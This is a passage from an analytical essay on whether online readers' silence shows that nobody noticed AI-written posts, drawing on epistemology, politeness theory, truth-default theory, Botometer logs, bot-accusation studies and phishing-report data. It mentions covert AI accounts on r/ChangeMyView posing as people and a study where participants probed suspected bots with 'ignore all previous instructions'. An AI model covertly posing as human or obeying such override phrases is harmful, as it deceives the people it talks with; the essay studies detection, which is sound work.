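People often dismiss such arguments with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to an 1895 dispute about boulders in England that didn't match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had brought some of them over as anchors, and asked where the terminal moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front edge. Thomas Sheppard answered that a possible moraine had already been found, and that an ice sheet could have existed without one. He credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

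Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell replied that the sea "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities", and that hardly any had turned up. Brewer sees no real contradiction, because a single moraine might easily be missing, but a sea that covered a whole country would almost certainly have left marks somewhere.

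The philosopher Elliott Sober expressed this in terms of probability in 2009. As Brewer explains, Sober showed that missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis if the evidence would very probably have turned up had the hypothesis been true, and only slightly if it probably wouldn't have. Strictly speaking, the slogan is therefore false, but people can use it without being challenged because they treat a small difference as no difference.

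That rounding matters little for a single forum reader, whose silence favours "nobody noticed" by a factor of only 1.01 in the second table. But if readers are independent, their factors multiply, giving 2.7 for 100 silent readers and 152 for 500. So the weakness of each member's silence as evidence is not a good reason to dismiss the silence of a large forum. A better reason for caution is that the members' silences may not be independent.

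Brewer thinks Sober's account leaves something out. The geologist Robert Stern argues that plate tectonics, the movement of the plates that make up the Earth's outer shell, paused for much of the planet's middle age, because certain rocks it produces are missing from that period. Erosion or heat could have destroyed them, but Stern answers that evidence of plate tectonics survives from both before and after the gap, so it should have survived from the gap as well. Brewer objects that some catastrophe could have wiped out the evidence from that period alone. But he defends arguing from the missing rocks, because it gives geologists definite assumptions to check.

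Researchers could check a silent forum in the same way. If its archive contains accusations against other accounts from the months of the experiment, nothing was suppressing all accusations, and *s* must be small. Accusations from just before and after the experiment would be weaker support, because the moderators could have enforced the rules more strictly during it. Brewer's argument is a good reason to run such checks, but the silence is no stronger as evidence until somebody runs them.

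### Does silence mean acceptance?

Some philosophers give silence more weight. Sanford Goldberg argues that people in a conversation may presume by default that a silent listener hasn't rejected what the speaker asserted. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Conversation is cooperative, and listeners who silently reject a claim risk misleading everyone else about their own view. Competent speakers know this, so they expect one another to voice disagreement. Goldberg also cites everyday practice, such as proverbs in ten languages to the effect that silence is consent, and some organisations' rule of adopting a proposal if nobody objects.

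If this presumption covered suspicions about machines, a researcher could treat silence as a sign that readers took the author for a person, and critics would have to show why the presumption failed. But Goldberg allows many exceptions, and several apply to a forum like r/ChangeMyView. The presumption fails if objecting is difficult, improper or burdensome, if the matter is too trivial, or if the exchange isn't cooperative. In the abstract of *The Promise and Pitfalls of Online 'Conversations'*, Goldberg (2021) also writes that conversations on social media "rarely seem to make the grade" as good ones.

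Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects the presumption itself. In her view, exceptions should be unusual, but people have reasons to keep quiet in nearly every conversation. They save their objections for when someone will listen. Those with little power may find objecting futile or dangerous, some people are shy, and many are tired or busy. Silence can also have opposite meanings in the same setting. Lackey quotes Takie Sugiyama Lebra's observation that, when Japanese groups make decisions, silence can be polite acquiescence or disagreement. Others usually can't tell why someone is silent, so Lackey doubts that they can reasonably infer anything from silence in general.

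Goldberg answers that we accept other defaults with many exceptions, such as believing what people tell us. In the abstract of his chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*, he adds that the presumption helps explain what is wrong with silencing people under oppression. Tanesini replies in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* that such norms promote silencing because they overlook differences in power.

Much of this dispute is about what people are entitled to presume and when they have a duty to object. A researcher who wants to estimate *a* needs to know *v*, how often people who notice a machine speak up. Someone could be entitled to presume that silence means acceptance and still be wrong most of the time. Lackey's examples are more relevant to *v*, since they suggest that it varies a great deal and is hard for outsiders to guess. But she gives reasons for silence, not rates, so her argument doesn't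 show that *v* is low on any particular forum. Klieber's conclusion that the meaning of a silence has to be worked out case by case suits this problem better than a general presumption in either direction.

Even if Goldberg is right, his presumption applies to assertions. If Marta writes that copper spray cures blight and Chloe lets it pass, Marta may presume that Chloe hasn't rejected the claim about copper. But Marta never asserted that she was human, so Chloe had no such claim to reject. Some of the Zurich accounts did make claims about who they were. But the forum exists for argument, and a member who disputed a comment's reasoning wasn't silent, even if they didn't mention who had written it. Klieber distinguishes this kind of silence from saying nothing at all, and takes Goldberg to be writing only about the latter.

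### When silence is strong evidence

Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus quotes the full Latin maxim behind many of these proverbs, that a silent person counts as agreeing if they ought to have spoken and were able to. For suspicions about a machine, the corresponding conditions are that speaking up is easy, expected and rewarded, and that the record reliably preserves whatever people say. All four conditions raise *v*, and a reliable record also lowers *s*.

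Silence in the news is stronger evidence that something hasn't happened when reporters would be likely to cover it. In the newspaper column *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg writes that a fan who hears nothing about a star player's trade can reasonably conclude that it hasn't happened yet, because sports reporters compete to break such stories. A friend of Goldberg's denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, arguing that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen sharply, but the decline had received relatively little coverage.

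Most people seem to make some allowance for these conditions. Young and colleagues had 325 people read short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about the results of a tax policy. Participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member of parliament, who might not have known the answer. They also drew stronger conclusions when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street. In every dialogue, however, someone asked the politician directly. Nobody asked the members of r/ChangeMyView whether they suspected a machine, so they were not avoiding a question when they said nothing about it.

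A small study that meets the conditions can be more informative than a large forum. Suppose 50 people read a discussion, and each can press a private button to mark an author as a machine. They earn a small payment for every correct mark, and the software logs every press. If *v* is 0.9 and nobody marks a particular machine, the upper bound on *a* is 3 ÷ (50 × 0.9), or about 7%. With 1,532 Zurich readers and a *v* of 0.01, the bound was 20%.

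The button also warns readers that a machine may be present, so the result measures how often people detect AI when prompted to look for it. Warned readers probably notice more, so a low upper limit on how often they notice should hold for unwarned readers as well. The payment makes an unpressed button strong evidence that the reader noticed nothing, but it also encourages people like Gus, who suspects nearly everyone, to mark human authors. Unless the researchers charge for wrong marks, this makes a pressed button weaker evidence that the reader detected a machine.

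## Why do people who suspect a machine keep quiet?

Elif was nearly sure that Marta was a chatbot, yet she said nothing in the gardening chat. Whether it makes sense for someone like her to speak up depends on how sure she is and on what she stands to gain or lose. Let *p* be her confidence that Marta is a machine, *g* what she gains by exposing a machine, and *h* what she loses by accusing a real person. On average, speaking up pays only if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means only if

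p > h ÷ (g + h)

If a false accusation would hurt someone nine times as much as a correct one would help her, she needs to be more than 90% sure before making it. If she believes that one account in a hundred is a machine, reaching that threshold takes evidence that a machine would be about 900 times as likely as a person to produce.

People don't do this arithmetic while chatting about gardening, but it helps sort the explanations for silence. Politeness raises *h*, while indifference and the hope that somebody else will speak lower *g*. A theory by the communication researcher Timothy Levine suggests a simpler explanation, that *p* rarely rises because most people never consider that they might be deceived.

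### The risk of insulting a real person

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explain much of polite speech through *face*, the public image that people want others to respect. "Are you a bot?" threatens the face of a human listener because it suggests that they write like a machine. In their theory, the weight of such a threat is the sum of the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how offensive the act is in their culture. As the weight grows, speakers move from blunt remarks to softened ones, then to hints, and finally to silence.

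This predicts that people who suspect a machine will ask directly less often, and hint more often, when a mistake would hurt more. *REALITYTEST* comes close to testing this prediction. In one scenario, "Charlie" from a children's charity asks for a monthly donation and answers every hesitation almost instantly. Participants were told that they were starting to wonder whether Charlie was real, and were asked what they would say next to find out. Because the researchers supplied the suspicion, differences between scenarios should mostly reflect how people act on it rather than whether they have it.

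Each participant responded to four scenarios, which produced 3,152 written or spoken responses in five languages. Besides the direct questions, personal questions and tests mentioned earlier, 3.2% of the responses used a trick that works on some language models, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions and give a pancake recipe. Among the participants who did not probe explicitly, some carried on with the conversation or ended it, and some checked whether the organisation was genuine. Others misread the task and wrote things like "I would ask if it was an AI", which does not suggest reluctance to ask.

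In the dating scenarios, participants asked direct questions less often and often asked for proof instead. The researchers' regression implies that the odds of choosing a test, such as a video call, over a direct question were about nine times as high in dating as in customer service. Brown and Levinson would expect this, since "Can we video call?" is a hint that a real match can take as flirtation.

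But direct questions were also rarer in the scam scenarios, and few people worry about insulting a scammer. The researchers suggest that high stakes may have drawn attention away from the partner's identity. The rarity of direct questions is therefore not enough to show that people were being polite. The scenario also did little to predict what any one person would say. Including it in a statistical model raised the share of responses classified correctly from 37.3% to 42.6%. Age, language and experience with AI helped even less.

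The scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody could take offence, and the instructions gave participants permission to ask, which real daters don't have. For both reasons, fewer people may ask outright in real life than the 30.9% who did in the study. But someone with money or hopes at stake may be keener to know.

### What a false accusation does

The fear of hurting a real person is more reasonable because false accusations can do harm. The Reddit threads collected for *REALITYTEST* include "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me" and "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI". The harm can be more serious at universities. In Dolan (2026), *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, the psychologist Andras Molnar says some instructors see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and points to a growing number of lawsuits over students whom colleges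 failed or expelled on suspicion. The lawsuits show that a wrong accusation can seriously harm a student, but not how many accusations are wrong.

An experiment in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives an idea of the smaller, everyday harm. The researchers asked 647 people in the US to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thank-you note or a nanny's job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. They told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a standardised score.

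| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants who believed a chatbot had written the email thought much less of Alex, and one called him "lazy and insincere". Merely raising the possibility also lowered the score by 0.30 compared with saying nothing. A forum accusation that nobody can confirm or refute leaves readers in much the same position as the "could be either" group, so a human author could lose some standing even if most readers don't believe the accuser.

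Zhu and Molnar suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that people may consider a false accusation worse than being naive, and so treat others as innocent until proven guilty. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, people may dismiss their suspicions as well as keep quiet about them.

### Reluctance to show distrust

A person can reveal distrust without accusing anyone, for example by turning down advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) is about people who receive advice from someone with a conflict of interest. The title is the paper's term for the worry that the adviser will take a refusal to mean "I think you are biased or corrupt". The paper reports three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment with real money.

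In a field test the researchers described in the Los Angeles Times, 8% of passengers chose a lottery when they received no advice. When a man advised them to take it, 20% did. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they said they trusted him less. Passengers explained that refusing would have felt like insinuating that the bonus had biased him.

If people react to suspected machines in the same way, a participant who follows a chatbot's suggestions may trust it less than one who ignores them, so friendly cooperation is poor evidence that nobody noticed. But anxiety about insinuation may not explain the whole jump from 20% to 42%. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The burden of disclosure* that people also comply because they feel obliged to serve an adviser's interests once they know about them, so disclosing a bonus can sound like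 asking for a favour.

The comparison with covert AI is also imperfect, because the adviser had brought up his own bonus, which gave a refusal an obvious meaning. Marta never brought up what she was, so Elif can ignore her advice on tomatoes without insinuating anything. If Ben joked that Marta sounded like ChatGPT, ignoring her advice could look like agreeing with him. Insinuation anxiety therefore seems more likely to keep people quiet after someone has raised the subject than before. It should also fade as Elif becomes certain that Marta is a machine, since a machine can't feel insulted, although other members may still think Elif rude.

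### Sensing a lie without accusing anyone

The psychologists ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* that people detect lies better than they admit, even to themselves. In typical experiments, people correctly judge whether a speaker is lying 54% of the time, recognising 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies. The three psychologists think it is risky to call someone a liar. An accuser who is wrong looks too quick to attack others' character, and even a correct accusation can provoke an angry denial and damage the relationship. They propose that the mind therefore registers lies but keeps the information mostly out of awareness until being fooled would do more harm than showing distrust.

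Someone who registers a lie only unconsciously doesn't count as having noticed. If the theory applied to covert AI, it would therefore mostly predict a low noticing rate, *a*, whereas ordinary politeness predicts a low voicing rate, *v*. The theory also predicts that people will become more accurate when they risk less by making an accusation.

The most relevant evidence that ten Brinke and colleagues cite is an experiment with a secret traitor in a group task. No participant reported suspicion during the task, but when the researchers later revealed that there had been a traitor, 66% identified the right person. Ten Brinke and colleagues think the end of the task made distrust less socially risky and gave people access to what they already knew. But people who learn that someone betrayed them can also reinterpret what each member did, without having sensed anything at the time. The 66% figure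 is also less impressive if the groups were small. In a group of three, an innocent member would be right half the time by guessing.

In another study, people who had just thought about their own death judged possible lies. They caught 48% of the lies after reading a message about the importance of honesty, but only 34% after reading one about group solidarity. These figures cover only lies, so the solidarity message may have made people less willing to call anything a lie, much as Elif raises her threshold in front of the group. This would still support the idea that accusations are socially risky, and would mean that the risk can affect even answers given to a researcher. It would not show that people secretly knew which statements were lies. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, Levine (2019) disputes the broader claim that indirect or unconscious measures detect lies better than asking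 people does.

The theory also fits covert AI less well than it fits human lying. Some of the cues that ten Brinke and colleagues list, such as pressed lips and an uncertain voice, can't appear in a chatbot's text, although the text can still be evasive or short on detail. Their framework helps explain why people hesitate to accuse, but it only weakly supports the claim that silent forum readers somehow knew they were reading a machine's writing.

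### Waiting for someone else

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. People in a group may leave the reporting to others, or take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

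A forum member who suspects that an account is a machine may doubt herself when she sees 20 replies that treat it as human. If this is a major cause of silence, people with suspicions should voice them less often in front of large audiences than small ones. Accusations should also come in clusters, because the first one encourages other doubters to speak. People should speak up more in a one-to-one chat, since nobody else can do it for them.

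The studies discussed here don't test these predictions for covert AI, and smoke is more alarming than a suspicious comment and harder to mistake for something innocent. In the one relevant case, Logan MacGregor says he didn't report the Zurich account he had identified because he wasn't a moderator at the time. He seems to have seen it as someone else's job. There is also some support for clustering. Ten Brinke and colleagues cite a study in which groups that discussed possible lies were 60% accurate, compared with 54% when the researchers statistically combined individual judgments. They think a shared search puts each person's reputation at less risk. But it begins only after someone has raised the question.

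### Not caring enough to ask

Some people may suspect a machine but have little reason to mention it. A customer whose refund arrives doesn't need to know who arranged it, and someone bored by a chat can close the window. If indifference is the main reason for silence, people should stay quiet most often where the content is useful no matter who wrote it. Politeness wouldn't lead to that pattern, because asking a helpdesk agent "are you a bot?" is less insulting than asking a date.

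The *REALITYTEST* responses fit that prediction fairly well. Allowing for other factors, participants were most likely to skip asking whether the agent was human in customer service and medical triage, and least likely in dating, even though the researchers had told all of them to find out. Some of these responses may reflect concern about something else. The researchers counted "Will you personally be handling my case?" as skipping the question, because it asks about the service, not whether the agent is human.

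People who suspect a machine and leave are harder to count. The dating match who mistook a real person for an AI bot vanished without accusing anyone, and her last messages may have looked normal. In an experiment, she might appear only as a dropout. When researchers set a minimum time, as they did for the video calls with AI avatars, people may stay despite their suspicion.

Indifference is a poor explanation for silence about personal messages, because Zhu and Molnar's participants judged Alex harshly for using a chatbot. It also doesn't fit well with the anger on r/ChangeMyView after members learned of the experiment. But that anger was partly about the researchers' deception, and a member who would not have minded one helpful bot could still object to a secret study.

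### The possibility that most people never suspect

These explanations all concern people who at least faintly suspect a machine. Levine's *When to believe lies* describes truth-default theory, which holds that most people have no such suspicion. People are usually honest, and communication would break down if everyone checked every statement. So people believe each other by default and don't consider deception unless something triggers the thought. Even in experiments that ask them to spot lies, they believe more often than they doubt. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports that people seldom assess honesty without prompting. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation.

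If this is right, Chloe, who took Marta for a keen gardener, is the typical member of the gardening chat. She kept quiet because she noticed nothing, and the researcher is right to read her silence that way.

Zhu and Molnar's results are strong support for this view. The participants who had heard nothing about AI were rating an imaginary sender in private, so they had no reason to fear insulting anyone. Their average impression was still practically the same as that of people who believed Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's rating is an average of the "human" and "chatbot" ratings, weighted by how likely the reader thinks each is. For the group told that it could be either, this gives

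p = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39)

or about 19%. The same formula gives no sign of suspicion at all in the group that had heard nothing. Even at the edge of the 95% confidence interval, where that group's score would be 0.08 below the "human" score, the implied probability is only about 6%.

Ignorance about AI doesn't explain this, because nearly half of the participants had used a chatbot for a message to someone in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that about 32% of Americans did so weekly. These results fit poorly with a third view, the psychologist Street's adaptive account, in which people make informed guesses from context when the clues are weak. A reader who reasoned that way should have rated Alex a little lower. Zhu and Molnar's participants seem to have used what they knew about AI only after the researchers brought it up. According to Dolan, a second experiment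 seven months later, with 654 people and new material such as a dating profile, produced the same pattern, and frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others.

The method could miss some suspicion. Someone who thinks "maybe ChatGPT wrote this" but gives Alex the benefit of the doubt would leave the same ratings as someone who never had the thought. Zhu and Molnar also asked participants for first impressions in their own words, and analysed whether the words were positive or negative. The data are public, so someone could count how many people in the uninformed group mentioned AI. The experiment also concerned a real person who might have used a chatbot. Readers may find it easier or harder to imagine that the person doesn't exist.

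People do become suspicious without a researcher's help. Some readers voice suspicion in online book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which concerns such reviews, lists possible giveaways such as inconsistent author identities and chatbot prompts left in the text. Most respondents in the *REALITYTEST* survey also recalled having had such doubts about a partner. Both findings are consistent with Levine's theory, because a leftover prompt is an obvious trigger and those respondents would include anyone who had one doubtful exchange in hundreds. But if researchers can name a trigger after every case of suspicion, no case could count against the theory. To test it, they have to say beforehand what will count as a trigger. Molnar told Dolan that his team is now looking at candidates such as high stakes and bad personal experiences.

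### Where the predictions differ

Silence alone doesn't show whether a forum is full of polite sceptics or trusting readers, but the two groups should react differently when something changes.

| Change | If people suspect but keep quiet | If people mostly don't suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting becomes private and free, and nobody mentions AI | Many reports of machines appear | Few appear |
| An obvious giveaway appears, and accusing stays costly | Public accusations rise only a little | Suspicion jumps, and some people voice it |
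| A mistake would hurt the other person more | People replace direct questions with hints and tests | Little changes, since few had any doubts |
| The machine's partner has seen no giveaway | Disguised tests are already common | Such tests are rare |

A button labelled "report AI" would make reporting easier and also bring machines to mind, so both views predict more reports. To tell the views apart, a test has to either make reporting easier or bring machines to mind, but not both.

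Zhu and Molnar came close to the first kind of test. They used private ratings, didn't mention AI, and found hardly any suspicion. *REALITYTEST* is closer to the second, since it planted the suspicion and then showed that people approached a date and a helpdesk differently. The results are compatible if most people don't suspect a well-written message and those who do are careful about how they ask.

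Truth-default theory may fit the Zurich experiment well. The researchers had checked the comments before posting them, and a typical reader would have seen only one in a thread, so there was little to arouse suspicion. If MacGregor remembers correctly, he saw the same account in several threads, which gave him a reason for suspicion that most readers lacked.

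## Does behaviour reveal suspicion that people never state?

The *REALITYTEST* participants described what they would say to a suspected machine, but nobody observed them in that situation. People often wrongly predict how they would act in awkward situations, and psychologists have measured this error for responses to harassment and racism. Researchers can also look for suspicion in people's behaviour.

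### Predicted and actual objections

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The psychologists then staged the interview with 50 other women, who believed they were applying for a research assistant job, and filmed them with a hidden camera. The male interviewer asked half of them the three harassing questions among 13 ordinary ones. He asked the other half odd but harmless questions, such as whether people found them morbid.

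| Response to the harassing questions | Women who imagined them (197) | Women who faced them (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Ask why he asked, or call the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Answer or ignore it without objecting | 32% | 52% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Report him to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |
| Feel angry | 27% | 16% |
| Feel afraid | 2% | 40% |

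Even the 40% who questioned him did so gently and late. Most of them asked why he had wanted to know, and four in five of those waited until he invited questions at the end. A transcript that stopped a minute earlier would have contained hardly any objections. Another fifth of the women asked for clarification ("Desirable? In what way?"), which a reader of the transcript could easily take for an ordinary reply. The more afraid a woman felt, the less likely she was to challenge him, so silence was not a sign of contentment.

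With only 25 women, a true refusal rate of up to about 11% could have produced no refusals by chance, but that is still far below 68%. The women who imagined the interview were about three years younger on average. They also weren't hoping for a job, which probably partly explains why they imagined themselves so bold.

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues reported a similar gap for racism in 2009. Some participants read about or watched a racist incident and predicted their reactions, while others witnessed it in person. In a York University announcement, Kawakami said people expect to be very upset and to take action, but their real responses are "much more muted". According to National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, the researchers never asked the witnesses to confront the speaker.

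John Dovidio, one of the researchers, thinks unconscious bias makes a racist act seem less wrong to witnesses than they expect. According to the Yale Daily News, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie offered a kinder explanation, that people's emotions depend on the role they see themselves in. People who read about the incident think as egalitarians, while those in the room may have been thinking mainly as participants in an experiment. Either way, these witnesses seem to have kept quiet partly because they felt less than they had predicted, whereas many of the job applicants felt afraid.

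Both reasons could apply to someone who spots a machine. Elif might fear the reaction to an accusation, or a chatbot in the gardening chat might bother her less than she expected. So a survey that asks people whether they would speak up probably overestimates the voicing rate, *v*, and makes silence look more informative than it is. Suppose 100 people read a machine's comments and none objects. If a researcher sets *v* to 0.68 because 68% of people in a survey said they would object, the upper bound on the noticing rate is about 4%. If only 5% of those who notice actually object, the bound is about 60%.

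The size of the gap is less likely to carry over. The job applicants knew exactly what the interviewer had said and needed something from him, whereas a forum member can't be sure that a suspected machine is one and needs nothing from it. People also know they are supposed to object to racism and harassment, which may inflate their predictions, but few feel the same duty to expose a chatbot.

A study by Swim and Hyers, which Woodzicka and LaFrance cite, comes closer to measuring *v* because it recorded private thoughts as well as public replies. Of the women who thought of confronting someone over a sexist remark, 45% made no public reply. That figure excludes women who disliked the remark but never considered confronting anyone, so of all the women who noticed, probably more than 45% stayed silent.

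### Private checks on Botometer

Indiana University's Botometer let people check Twitter accounts in private. It examined an account's posts, contacts and timing, and returned a score from 0 (like a human) to 1 (like a bot). Elmas studied the service's logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which contain about 251 million queries.

Nearly all of those queries came from programs working through long lists of accounts. Elmas removed every requester that ever made more than 500 queries in a day, which cut only 4,280 of the 219,414 requesters but 97.5% of the queries. He also removed requesters that made more than ten queries with a median gap of under ten seconds between them, because nobody reads a result page that fast. He then counted a requester's repeated queries about the same account on the same day as one check, which left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts.

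The limits are somewhat arbitrary, and the strictest version he tried kept fewer than half as many queries, though the kinds of accounts that people checked stayed much the same. But scripts can produce activity that looks a lot like a crowd of suspicious people. Without the ten-second rule, the number of occasions on which several requesters checked the same account on one day would have risen from 1,859 to 7,004.

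| | Accounts that people checked | Twitter accounts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| 30 days old or younger | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Computer-generated username | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweets mainly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

People mostly checked older accounts with more followers, although the stereotypical bot is a new account whose name ends in a string of digits. They checked accounts with computer-generated usernames only slightly more than their share. They disproportionately checked accounts that promoted something or posted about politics or cryptocurrency, and rarely checked fans of Korean pop groups, many of whom post constantly and repetitively under pseudonyms.

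Accounts also tended to be unusually active on the day somebody first checked them. They appeared in a 1% sample of tweets on 23.9% of those days, compared with 16.5% of randomly chosen days. This fits Levine's view that something has to trigger suspicion. But an account that posts more, or has more followers, also has more readers who might check it, and the logs don't record how many readers each account had. Suppose ten of one account's 10,000 readers check it, and two of another account's 100 readers do. The first account looks more suspicious because it was checked more often, even though the second account's readers were 20 times as likely to check.

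Elmas found some evidence that accounts people check repeatedly are more likely to be bots. The median Botometer score was 0.34 for accounts checked once and 0.62 for the 530 accounts checked at least 50 times. Across all accounts, though, the rank correlation between the number of checks and the score was only 0.05. Five out of six accounts were checked only once, and their scores varied widely. Botometer may also have caused some of the pattern, since a user who posts a high score online could prompt others to check the same account.

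Suspensions are a more independent test. At least five different requesters checked each of 801 accounts within a single day, and Twitter later suspended 22.3% of these, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. The difference remained after Elmas controlled for scores, followers, political content and the date. So when several people check the same account within a day, they seem to be responding to something real about it. But Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation. The result also covers only checks made within one day, so it doesn't show that accounts with many checks spread over a year were more likely to be suspended.

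People may check an account with Botometer without suspecting that it is a bot. In the largest cluster, 217 requesters checked Elon Musk's account on 5 August 2022, while he was fighting Twitter in court over how many bots it had. Hardly any of them can have thought he was a bot. Botometer also let users label an account after checking it, and 3,528 of the 5,710 labels were "human". Most of the written explanations for that label cited identity or ownership, such as users saying that the account was their own or that they knew its owner. Many of these users were apparently testing Botometer or disputing a score. People who leave labels may be unusual, but at least half of the requesters who appeared on only one day checked just one account, which could have been their own.

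The logs show how large this private activity was, but they can't give the noticing rate, because nobody knows how many people saw each account. They can't give *v* either, because Elmas didn't link the checks to what the same people said in public. An average of 218 requesters a day is a tiny fraction of Twitter's users, which could mean that few people suspected anything, or that few of those who did had heard of Botometer. The logs also end seven months after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly concern an older kind of bot.

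### When "bot" is an insult

Many Twitter users openly accused each other of being bots. In *You Are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2024) collected about 22 million English replies containing the word "bot" from 2007 to 2022. They trained a language model on 2,000 expert-labelled examples, and it classified 9,069,182 of the replies as accusations.

Until 2016, accusers used "bot" in the same way as words such as "software", "script" and "machine", often for accounts that posted the same greeting over and over. From 2017, they used it most like "troll", "idiot" and "moron". By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that provoked accusations concerned political disputes such as elections and vaccines. Others came from exchanges in which two users repeatedly called each other bots. In a sample of American users, most accusers leaned left and most of their targets leaned right.

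Assenmacher and colleagues also looked up Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called a bot. The scores were mostly high for accusations made before 2017 and much lower for later ones. In the early years, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.23), but later there was almost no correlation (0.08).

These scores may make the accusers look less accurate than they were. For more than a third of the direct accusations, the original tweet or account had disappeared before the researchers collected the data, and Botometer can't score an account that no longer exists. If Twitter had deleted the most obvious bots, the accounts that remained would look more human. Botometer also makes mistakes. But deletions don't explain why accusers began to use "bot" as an insult, like "moron".

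People who accuse someone of being an AI don't always mind insulting them. In the gardening chat, a false accusation would hurt someone Elif likes. In a fight about vaccines, the insult may be the purpose, and the accuser loses nothing if the target is human. An accusation that is too rude for one forum can also be routine on another.

Miklian and Katsos found that the share of accusations of AI writing that used a pejorative label, nearly always "slop", rose more than tenfold on both Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. Older words for fakery, such as "shill", showed no such rise. When they compared human comments that drew accusations with similar ones that didn't, they found that the prose features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict who was accused.

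Amazon reviewers sometimes use "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 bestseller reviews with three stars or fewer, and 4.4% of them alleged that AI wrote the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers cited solid evidence, and sometimes several reviewers of the same book did so independently. Others were just complaining about shallow writing. Books published before ChatGPT offer a check, because any reviewer who says a chatbot wrote one is either mistaken or not speaking literally.

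Voiced suspicion can thus overstate noticing as well as understate it. Let *w* be the share of people who don't suspect a machine but call the author one anyway. The share of readers who post an accusation is then

av + (1 − a)w

Suppose that 1,000 people read a machine's comments, 10 of them notice that a machine wrote them, and one of those 10 says so. Another five call the author a bot because they dislike its politics, so the thread contains six accusations. A researcher who knows that *v*, the probability that someone who notices says so, is 0.1 and counts all six accusations as genuine will conclude that 60 people noticed. Accusations against human authors in similar arguments would give an estimate of *w*, how often people who noticed nothing make accusations.

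### Phishing emails that nobody reports

Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, offer a cleaner way to separate noticing from speaking up. Many employers test their staff by sending fake ones and providing a button for reporting them. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) explains that such tests concern both whether employees identify a suspicious email and whether they report it. Reports go to the IT department, the employer wants them, and they insult nobody. If people stayed silent only because they feared the consequences of accusing someone, nearly everyone who recognised a phishing email would report it.

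*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) uses data on 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked the link in 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%. In the campaigns that tracked opening, they opened 35.15%. If that rate held for every campaign, employees opened at least 17% of all the emails without clicking or reporting, about half of those they opened.

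The logs don't show what these employees thought. If everyone who opened an email without clicking recognised it as phishing, then at most about a quarter of those who recognised one reported it. If only a quarter of that group recognised it, and the rest were busy or uninterested, nearly everyone who recognised one may have reported it. Some reports also came from employees who had already clicked and been taken to a page revealing the test.

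To find *v*, researchers have to measure recognition as well. In *Phishing in the Wild* (2023), 153 employees of a US national laboratory received a fake phishing email without warning during an ordinary working day, then filled in questionnaires that included how suspicious the email had seemed. Their answers about suspicion helped predict whether they fell for it, so the answers were informative, although people who had clicked may have remembered less suspicion than they felt. Combined with a log of reports, such answers would give the share of suspicious employees who told anyone. Interviewers in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training inside a company, asked employees whether they had noticed that an email looked suspicious and, separately, whether they had reported it.

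Interviewing only people who report their suspicions misses those who stay silent. For *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 university employees about why people report, all chosen from those who had reported an email. Such interviews can reveal good reasons for speaking up, but an employee who recognises every phishing email and simply deletes it would never be in the sample. Studies of people who post bot accusations likewise leave out anyone who suspects a bot and says nothing.

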